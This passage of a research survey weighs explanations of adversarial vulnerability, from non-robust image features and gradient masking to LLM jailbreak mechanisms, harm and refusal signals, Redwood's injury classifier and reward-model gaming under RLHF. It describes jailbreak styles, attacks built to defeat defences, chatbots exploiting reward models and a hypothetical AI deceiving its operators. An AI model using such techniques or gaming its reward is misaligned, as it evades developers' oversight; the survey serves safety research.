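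In Taori and colleagues' larger collection, resistance to computed attacks had almost no relationship with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 among classifiers that had either extra training data or a technique meant to make them robust.

Adversarial training can produce the opposite of CLIP's profile. Geirhos and colleagues compared five versions of one network trained with different amounts of it. The versions with more adversarial training had a stronger shape bias but did worse on randomly distorted pictures. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. However, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had positive effective robustness on nearly identical frames of a video, although standard networks were usually at least as accurate on them.

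These results count against the idea that both kinds of robustness depend on a single quality, how well a model has learned to see, because models have gained a lot of each kind without the other. The results don't refute the first step of the argument, since every successful attack may still exploit a mistaken feature. A model that does very well on sketches and photographs might keep a few such features that those pictures rarely expose, and an attacker needs only one.

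However, if this defence is right and a few leftover flaws are enough for an attacker, a model could be as accurate as a person on every ordinary test and still be easy to fool. The view would then predict robustness only for a system with practically no flaws, and would give no reason to expect robustness at human level.

### A defence modelled on the eye

A supporter could also reply that the models above do not yet see as people do, and that a model that did would be robust. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to build a classifier closer to human vision. They traced adversarial examples to a mismatch between how people classify objects and what a network learns from static labeled images. People and networks agree on most images, including noisy ones, but an attacker searches for the ones where they disagree.

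The human eye makes constant tiny movements, and its resolution falls off away from the centre of view, so the brain receives many shifted and blurred versions of the same object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated this by giving the network four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. They added noise to each copy, shifted it by up to three pixels and slightly altered its contrast and colour.

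They also used the network's intermediate layers, the stages of processing between the picture and the final answer. When an attack changes the final layer's output for a picture of a dog to "car", the intermediate layers still mostly indicate a dog. The defence therefore takes a prediction from each of several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax uses a middling score for each category, such as the third-highest, because an average would let one layer badly affected by the attack outweigh the rest.

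The results would have been the best evidence yet for the unfinished-competence view. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, at a budget of 8/255. These figures were comparable to those of the best adversarially trained models. When they altered a picture to make the network classify it as a cat, the changes looked to a person like parts of a cat rather than noise. They hypothesized that, in general, a model will also be robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people.

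Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then attacked the defence with methods designed for it. They trained it with the published code, which did not include the larger models behind the 72%. Under the standard set of attacks, its robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Their own attacks reduced these figures to 11% and 14%.

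The earlier tests had failed because of gradient masking. The attack changes a picture step by step, each time in the direction that raises the loss. The defence's random noise and its CrossMax rule made the loss surface so jagged that the attack got stuck, although successful adversarial examples were close by. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by rebuilding the network's last layer so that every picture had an adversarial example within reach. The original attack found only 60% of them.

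To get round the obstacle, they attacked a copy of the network that replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers, then used the resulting images against the real defence. With a longer search, this cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33%. Averaging the attack's calculations over many random runs lowered it to 28%, and further tuning to 11%. The test used only 100 images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

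Fort found that a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation had allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version, which uses separate code to check the finished pictures against the original defence.

Many of the attacks on this network look meaningful to people, as they often do for models that resist attacks. Yet the network resists very little, so it is a counterexample to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's hypothesis. Four noisy copies of a picture only crudely imitate an eye, and a more faithful imitation might do better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from human vision can help build intuition for a defence but are not a trustworthy sign of robustness.

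### How fast care grows with power

Sufficiently capable systems would not necessarily be safe even if robustness did improve with every gain in general ability, because reasoning about a system at the limit of competence hides how strong its abilities are relative to one another.

If a system's power (how much it can do) is $x$ and its care (how well it foresees and guards against its own failures) is $\sqrt{x}$, then its care is 10 when its power is 100, and 100 when its power is 10,000. Both grow without limit, but care per unit of power falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and keeps falling. If care grew as $x^2$ instead, both would still grow without limit, but the system would be far safer at every point.

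This is also why a model that is more careful than a person may still not be careful enough. People are far better than chimpanzees at judging the dangers of advanced technology, but they may not judge them well enough to handle the technology they can build.

A powerful system might notice that its care is lagging and redesign itself, but noticing the problem and looking for a remedy both require the care it lacks. The problem may also never arise in practice, because a system only slightly wiser than humans might be extremely cautious. The argument alone doesn't decide between these possibilities, so we have to measure the relative rates.

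FAR.AI's essay suggests comparing the scaling laws for robustness and capability, the curves that relate each to the size of a model or its training. If robustness improves more slowly than capability, the gap widens as models grow. If both improve at the same rate, the gap may stay constant, and it closes only if robustness improves faster. In the three CLIP models, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 59.9% to 70.7% while accuracy under the multi-step attack stayed at zero, so the gap widened by 10.8 points for that attack and budget.

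## The view that the training objective is at fault

A feature can help a model do the task it learned without being one that people want it to use. An image classifier learns from pictures and labels, and training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not people would use it to define a dog, as they would fur and four legs. If a faint pattern in the pixels reliably occurs in pictures labeled "dog", a classifier that uses the pattern is doing its task well. An attacker who alters the pattern exposes a difference between that task and the one people intended. On this view, the attacked model is competent, and getting better at the same task would not remove the difference.

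### Features that predict but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into something that experiments could test. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. With two categories, written $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

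$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it stays correlated after the attacker has made the most damaging change $d$ within the budget $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\min_{d \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+d)\,] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is correlated with the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and another has 0.3, and the attacker can lower either by 0.5. The first falls to 0.4, which still favours the right answer, but the second falls to −0.2, which favours the wrong one. Ordinary training uses both features because both help on ordinary pictures.

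To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with apparently wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture they chose a target category and altered the picture slightly until the classifier put it there. The budget limited the total change, which comes to about 2/255 per pixel value if spread evenly.
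3. They labelled the altered picture with the target category. A person would see a cat with the label "deer".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

They did the same with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
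|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong target for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence, because every cat in that version was labeled "deer". A classifier that learned from ears and legs would call an ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and the new classifier scored 43.7%. It must therefore have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also held for ordinary cats. This means the alterations did more than exploit quirks of the first classifier, since such quirks could not have helped the second one recognize cats.

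The version with random targets is weaker evidence, because an attack can nudge a robust feature towards the assigned label and a new model can learn from that faint signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. This explanation fails when the wrong target is fixed, because the robust features then point strongly to the wrong category and a nudge cannot reverse them.

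Non-robust features would also explain why an attack computed for one model often fools another, since two models trained separately on similar pictures will find many of the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's attacks.

### Removing the fragile features

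If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training pictures should produce a robust classifier without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this using an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values for both. The adjusted picture took on the features that the robust network used in the training picture, while its other features came from the unrelated picture and had no connection with the label. They then trained a new classifier on this "robustified" set by standard training. As a control, they built a second set the same way from an ordinary network.

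| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, half budget | Robust accuracy, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The classifier trained on the robustified set resisted many attacks, even though its training included no adversarial examples. It was much less robust than the network that supplied its features, and it lost about 10 points of clean accuracy. The theory predicts some loss of clean accuracy, since the discarded features were useful.

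Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes ought not to matter. A classifier treats an animal's tail no differently from any other pattern that predicts equally well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, suggests that people may miss these patterns because human eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns are spread too finely across the picture. If so, a classifier that uses them might be picking up real information that people lack.

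### Attacks that contain nothing useful

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks work without exploiting any useful features. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for changes to images that fooled a target network but not the other ten. These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard ones. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks.

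He then repeated the experiment, giving every picture of a class the same wrong label, such as "deer" for cats. A classifier trained on standard attacks scored 23.7% on ordinary test pictures, but one trained on the new attacks scored 2.5%. The second classifier had learned from the visible objects, and it gave the assigned wrong label for 75.9% of test pictures. Even with standard attacks, the assigned wrong label was more common than the right one, at 40.4%. When he limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel value, the right label was slightly more common. How much a new model learns from non-robust features therefore depends on the attack.

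Nakkiran also built a task in which vulnerability comes from overfitting, where a network learns the accidental details of its training set. The pictures are all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple rule solves the task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A network trained until it had fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost all test pictures after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data.

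He also objects that the definition is vacuous. For any robust feature, someone can construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all the real data. Every collection of pictures therefore has non-robust features, so finding them reveals nothing about the pictures.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that attacks can exploit plain defects and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the defects would not be enough, because an attacker could still use the features that help on ordinary pictures. They also conceded that their formal definition is looser than they would like. Their experiments do not depend on that definition, because a fragile copy of a robust feature would not have taught a new classifier to recognise unaltered pictures.

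The exchange is consistent with both causes. Better training could remove the vulnerability in the black and white pictures, as the unfinished-competence view predicts, but it would not stop a classifier from using a pattern that improves its score.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Changing the objective so that small alterations cannot affect the answer, the obvious remedy, can produce the opposite error, in which a model's answer stays the same even though a change alters what the picture shows. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance. They built pictures of very different things for which a network gave exactly the same probabilities across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They blame the standard loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the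 rest.

Defences against small changes can make this worse. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust by the usual measure, since no change affects its output. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a less extreme example. A classifier for handwritten digits can first turn each pixel black or white, whichever is nearer, which cancels most small attacks. But this step may also make two pictures identical when a person would see a 1 in one and a 4 in the other.

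Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the problem on a classifier whose makers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range per pixel could alter its answer. They looked for changes within that limit that turned one digit into another. Their program compared each digit with slightly rotated and shifted examples of other digits, then altered it to look more like the closest one. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

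People saw a different digit in 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones, but the classifier mostly kept its original answers. It agreed with people on 63% of the program's pictures and only 12% of the handmade ones, which is about as good as guessing. The proof correctly guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same, but the answer should have changed whenever people saw a different digit.

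Adversarial training had a similar effect. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the pictures where the alteration had changed people's answer, while a network trained against attacks of that size agreed on none. A budget of 0.4 is almost 13 times the common 8/255, so the problem is less severe at the usual setting. How high robust accuracy can go depends partly on whether people also relabel some pictures at 8/255.

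Choosing a better budget would not solve the problem in general. Replacing a small object in a photograph can change the image no more in total than adding noise that nobody notices, so a budget large enough to cover the noise also covers the replacement. The defender needs a measure of distance that always places pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had one could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example. The budget is therefore also an imperfect statement of what people want.

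### Conflicting objectives in language models

Developers train chatbots to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways this combination fails. In the first, which they call competing objectives, an attacker words a request so that refusing it would go against the model's training to follow instructions or to continue a text naturally. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model learns from a vast range of text but gets safety training on a much narrower range, so it may understand a request written in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

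Attacks built on these two ideas worked well against the leading models of early 2023. For each of 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against GPT-4, and the same was true of Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues tested whether the conflict itself mattered by reversing the instructions in one attack, which cut its success rate against GPT-4 from 25% to zero. Claude v1.3 refused every request that used role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it against such attacks, but other methods still worked.

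Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't fix either problem. A larger model trained on conflicting objectives still has to trade one off against another. Scale can also widen the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covers. When they wrote requests in a common text encoding, GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand them and complied with 3%.

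Of the two failure modes, only competing objectives is clearly a fault in the training objective. In mismatched generalisation, the objective may be right, since it rewards refusing harmful requests, while the training examples are too narrow. A supporter of the unfinished-competence view could call that a failure to generalise and expect better models to fail this way less often. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of particular failures as poorly understood.

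### Recognising harm and complying

A jailbreak counts as a failure of ability if the model didn't recognise the harm, and as a failure of motivation if it did. Researchers have tried to find out which by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the end of a user's request with those just before the reply. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered.

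*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests whether harmfulness and refusal are separate signals in a model. The researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful requests to get a "direction" for harmfulness, and found a direction for refusal in a similar way. They then gave the model harmless requests and asked it whether each could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. The paper also reports that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place.

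Other jailbreaks work differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined three types:

- Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal.
- Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal.
- Disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both.

Once the model began to write a harmful answer, the harm signal returned strongly for the persona and reworded requests, but only moderately for the disguised ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar signal in diffusion language models, which refine a whole reply over several steps instead of writing it word by word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median harm score was 0.998 when a model complied with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one. But a tenth of the refusals of harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the signal probably also partly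 reflects refusal.

These signals may reflect wording more than any understanding of harm. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 15 models on reworded or persuasively framed requests in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. The signal at the end of the request was largely independent of refusal, as Zhao and colleagues had found, but it became much less reliable. In every model, a simple classifier based on the words in the request ranked harm better than Zhao and colleagues' original detector. The signal just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But that signal largely tracked the decision to refuse, so it is a poor guide to what the model recognised.

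The evidence therefore supports a motivational explanation for only some jailbreaks. When a persona leaves the harm signal intact, the model has information it could have used to refuse, but its training failed to link that information to refusal. The failure looks more like a lack of ability when a disguise removes the signal. Even the persona case is uncertain, because information that researchers find in a network's activations may have little effect on its behavior.

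Whether an image classifier that uses non-robust features lacks ability depends on the task. It can predict labels but can't see as people do. This can be described as a lack of ability at the intended task or as competence at a different one, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both descriptions.

### What the view predicts

Almost any failure can be blamed on the objective after the fact, since some other objective would have penalised it. Researchers can test the view by changing the objective while holding competence, meaning performance on ordinary inputs, fixed. The new model should be much harder to fool than the old one if the objective is at fault, but about equally easy to fool if models are vulnerable because they are not yet competent enough.

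Ilyas and colleagues came close to this test when they trained one classifier on a robustified set and another on a control set. The first had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% at half the budget, while the second had 87.7% and 0.8%. Competence is a hard way to explain this difference in robustness, because the far more robust classifier was slightly less accurate on clean pictures. The experiment changed the training pictures and kept the loss the same, so it supports the view only if "objective" covers everything that defines the task.

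Chua and colleagues changed the loss to train a language model so that its harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests and stay low on harmless ones, both before the reply and during its first 32 tokens. Another term in the loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those it gave before this training. With this method, called HARC, the average success rate of four attacks on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, while its average score on five ability tests barely changed, from 66.8% to 67.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples cut attack success to 15.7%, but the model refused 23.9% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 3.5% under HARC.

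The view predicts this pattern, but the improvement was uneven. The attack that disguises requests as programming tasks still succeeded 29.0% of the time, down from 35.0%. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists, and these requests produce almost none. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, HARC cut the same attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%. They attribute the high initial rate to larger models' better understanding of such prompts.

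Chua and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC. The classifier modelled on the eye looked robust until Zhang and colleagues designed attacks for it, so HARC's figures may also overstate its robustness.

Changing the objective has not removed the vulnerability of image classifiers either. Adversarial training directly optimises worst-case performance within the perturbation budget, yet the best CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues reported still failed on 26% of pictures at a budget of 8/255. A person may no longer be able to recognise the original object in some of those pictures, and those failures occur because the budget is too large. The new objective already penalises the other failures, so a fault in the objective cannot explain them.

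## The view that worst-case reliability is a separate kind of property

Adversarial training targets worst-case performance directly and still leaves many failures, so worst-case reliability may be hard for reasons of its own. On this view, the useful distinction in AI safety is between average-case and worst-case properties, and resistance to attack would be a worst-case property. Ordinary classification errors and sycophancy would both be average-case problems, although one looks like a lack of ability and the other like a bad motive, because a tester can measure both by sampling and a developer can reduce both by training on the samples.

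*Summary of ML Safety Course* similarly treats robustness as a separate category. It distinguishes hazards (such as flu), exposure to them (such as meeting people who carry the virus) and vulnerability to them (such as old age). Alignment reduces hazards, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. But this classification can't show that robustness behaves differently from other properties. A better argument starts from the conditions under which good average behaviour is enough.

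### When the average is enough

Paul Christiano called such conditions the low-stakes setting. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers can retrain it before the losses become serious.

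Christiano also gave a formal version. It measures how good an outcome is by a number called utility, and compares the system with an aligned model that is about as capable. The goal is to keep the difference in total utility, known as the regret, within this bound:

$$\text{regret} \le O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

- $T$ is the number of decisions the system makes.
- $\rho$ is the most that any single decision can change the utility, supposing that the system behaves as an aligned model would from then on.
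- $k$ is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Developers can train on everything up to decision $t$ in time for decision $t + k$.
- $O$ means "at most a constant multiple of".

Suppose a shop uses a system to settle small refund claims. A wrong decision costs at most $1, so $\rho = 1$, and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, so $k = 100$. If the constant is 1, the shop loses at most $1 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = \$100{,}000$ over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions it loses at most $1 million, or one cent per decision. The average loss keeps shrinking towards zero as the shop makes more decisions, even though the total grows.

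The $\sqrt{T}$ comes from the theory of online learning, in which a model adjusts its parameters a little after each example. Suppose each adjustment has size $s$. If $s$ is small, the model takes a long time to move away from a bad starting point, which adds about $a/s$ to its total error for some constant $a$. If $s$ is large, single examples move the model too far, which adds about $bsT$ for some constant $b$. The sum of these two terms is smallest when $s = \sqrt{a/(bT)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{abT}$.

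The proof needs a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so that moving downhill always leads to the best parameters. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, provided training can find the aligned model about as easily as a misaligned one.

For convex losses, the bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an attacker. The attacker can cause failures, but each one becomes training data, and the total loss stays limited as long as some single model could have handled the whole sequence well. A low-stakes setting therefore remains low-stakes when there is an attacker.

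A possible catastrophe breaks the assumption that $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision in the example could cost $1 billion, the bound on total loss over a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too high to offer any protection. The bound on average loss would fall to one cent only after $10^{26}$ decisions. The first 100 decisions, made before any retraining takes effect, could already cost $100 billion. A system that corrupted its own training or took control of its developers' resources would also break the assumption about $k$, since the correction would never arrive.

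A system can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. The bound assumes that developers can score each decision correctly, so they still have to find a good objective. If people can't understand what a system is doing, things can go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that each look acceptable.

### One failure in 100,000

If a model fails on one ordinary input in 100,000, the shop can expect about ten failures in a million refund claims. Those failures would cost at most $10 in total, so nobody would spend much to prevent them.

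An opponent needs only one failure from the same model. By trying ordinary inputs at random, they have an even chance of finding one within about 69,000 attempts, which takes less than two hours at ten attempts a second. They can then reuse the failing input until somebody fixes the model, so the failure rate on their inputs is close to 100%.

If developers make ordinary failures ten times rarer, the shop's expected loss falls from $10 to $1, and the random search takes about 19 hours. A directed search may take hardly any longer than before, because its duration doesn't have to depend on how often random inputs fail, as with the linear classifier described earlier.

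When the stakes are high, rare failures matter even if nobody is trying to cause them. If each failure destroyed a power station, an average of ten failures per million decisions would be intolerable, and at that rate the chance of making a million decisions without a failure would be about one in 22,000. Worst-case reliability therefore requires failures to be both extremely rare on ordinary inputs and hard for an attacker to find, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

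Developers can make both demands easier by narrowing what counts as a failure. FAR.AI's 2023 essay describes a hypothetical reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing, but mistakenly gives 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs. An attacker with stickers can waste the passengers' time but can't make the car crash. Such a system needs worst-case reliability only against crashes, which is a much weaker requirement than being right about every input.

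### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to meet both demands in a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a task that was easy to judge and harmless to fail. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The new sentence was supposed to avoid introducing any new physical injury to a character, which the project used as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

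A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each proposed sentence contained an injury. The system rejected any sentence whose estimate was above a threshold, and the language model wrote another. Only a missed injury counted as a catastrophe, so the researchers could accept many false alarms, and they set the threshold at about 0.2%. At that threshold, the system rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this barely affected quality. Readers who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones a little over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

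The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples with no attacks among them. The researchers then added attacks in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the contractors' passages. The researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier, and people labelled them, which added 12,514 examples.
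3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and listed replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

Contractors had no perturbation budget and could write anything, provided other people agreed it described an injury. To keep the comparison fair, every classifier trained on the same number of examples, with attacks replacing some of the ordinary ones.

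| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold for rejection | 0.174% | 0.18% |

The 2,447 injurious sentences came from a random test set of 100,033. With the strict threshold, the classifier missed only about one in 1,200 of them, even before adversarial training. Yet a contractor without special tools could find a failure in 20 minutes. Redwood estimated that finding a failure by labelling random examples would have cost about $10,000, compared with $8 for a contractor with the tool. Most of that saving came from deliberately searching for failures, because the tool made contractors only about one and a half times as fast.

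Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed. Later classifiers also withstood most attacks aimed at earlier ones, while attacks aimed at the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of the remaining weaknesses had therefore been there from the start and were not created by fixing others.

The random test gave little evidence about whether ordinary failures had become rarer. With only two misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 10,000 to three in 1,000 injurious sentences, so even a several-fold improvement might have gone undetected. Ziegler and colleagues called for better ways to measure failures this rare.

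A few months later Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), published a more critical account of the project, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but it had fallen well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate. Ziegler also regretted that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive.

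The follow-up described a much more obvious failure than the contractors had usually found. A colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a character's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability to an injury, which was below the threshold. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a vague hint of a death the day before, so the classifier had been trained on few obvious injuries in odd surroundings.

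Ziegler suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise and flag telltale signs of the contractors' attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere, which would mean that part of the measured gain was not robustness. The team had updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the tool. More frequent updates would have stopped familiar tricks from working and forced contractors to find others. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages as safe, although most contained injuries.

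A more capable model might avoid some of these failures. In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 misjudged the exploding-eyes passage when asked directly but found the injury when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the passage came from an attack on a different model, and that the relevant test was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself. The same objection applies to any claim that a new model has solved an older model's worst case, because the new model has a worst case of its own.

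The study is therefore weak evidence about how far adversarial training can go. In UK AISI's jailbreak tests, later safeguards slowed attackers by much more than a factor of two. But far larger models showed the same gap between typical and worst-case behaviour in the 2025 competition, where people broke every model even though only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

### Whether human feedback can repair an exploited model

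FAR.AI's essay focused mainly on models that help train other models, such as the reward models described earlier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the chatbot in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model therefore seems to need worst-case reliability even when nobody is attacking it from outside.

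Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in the discussion under the essay. If developers keep collecting human judgements while the chatbot trains, the process can correct itself:

1. The chatbot learns to produce some kind of bad reply that the reward model overrates.
2. People see examples of these replies and rate them poorly.
3. The reward model learns from the new ratings, and the bad replies stop earning high scores.
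4. The chatbot may find another mistake, and the cycle repeats.

The people giving feedback must not be fooled, but the reward model can score some replies wrongly, as long as corrections arrive quickly enough. Its scores only have to be accurate, on the whole, for the replies that the current chatbot produces. A lack of robustness then only reduces sample efficiency, meaning that developers need more human ratings to get the same result. Greenblatt expected this loss of efficiency to shrink, because larger models tend to learn more from each example.

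Adam Gleave of FAR.AI accepted the mechanism but thought it could require an enormous number of corrections. If the reward model generalises well from each correction, the number might grow in proportion to the complexity of the task. If it has to be corrected on almost every exploit separately, the number could grow exponentially. Suppose a chatbot can use 20 tricks in any combination. A reward model that learns to ignore each trick wherever it appears needs 20 corrections, while one that has to be corrected on every combination needs more than a million. Gleave argued that at that point developers might as well drop the reward model and have people rate every reply.

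The regret bound doesn't settle this, because its constant depends on how hard the lesson is to learn. If the constant is too large, the system never runs long enough for its average loss to become small, even though its total loss grows only with $\sqrt{T}$.

Greenblatt answered that RLHF was already in wide commercial use, with no sign that the need for human ratings was a serious obstacle. Developers also penalise a chatbot for straying far from the model it started as, which limits how strongly it can optimise against the reward model. Gleave thought the same reasoning would imply that nobody needed to worry about safety, since chatbots had also become better behaved with each generation. Gleave expected the demand for ratings to rise once developers used RLHF to teach models to do things that people can't, rather than to bring out abilities the models already had.

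There is good evidence that chatbots exploit reward models. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), observed that developers could not run RLHF for long because a model soon learned to game the reward model. This fits Gleave's concern, but it also fits Greenblatt's view that the process is manageable, since developers knew about the problem and stopped in time. Tamber and colleagues' attacks on reward models don't show how many corrections online feedback would need, because those reward models had apparently not been trained on corrections of their own mistakes.

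In a later exchange, Gleave moved towards Greenblatt's description in the case of ordinary RLHF. Gleave wrote that, at worst, the chatbot would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. Two disagreements remained. Gleave thought that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily might train some part of a model to work against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect this. Gleave also argued that the repair fails on tasks too complex for people to judge, because the second step depends on people recognising a bad reply.

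Greenblatt had been discussing the low-stakes problem throughout, and agreed that robustness would be valuable where a single failure could be catastrophic. Online correction addresses FAR.AI's worry about training, where a bad reply requires one more rating. It helps much less when a deployed system's first serious failure can't be undone.

### A third category or a second axis

If worst-case reliability were a third category beside ability and motivation, worst-case failures should have more in common with one another than with other failures of ability or motivation. Redwood's own account of the injury classifier suggests they don't. The follow-up by dmz describes the classifier's misses as "a capability failure, not an intent alignment failure", since even a model trying its best could misread a sentence. The catastrophes that most worried the team would be deliberate, such as a system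 hacking into the data centre that runs it and feeding its operators false information. A model able to do that should also be able to refrain, if training has given it the right incentives.

The rival proposal classifies safety properties along two separate axes. The first is whether a property depends on what a model can do or on what it tries to do. The second is whether the property concerns typical inputs (the average case) or the most damaging ones (the worst case).

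| | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
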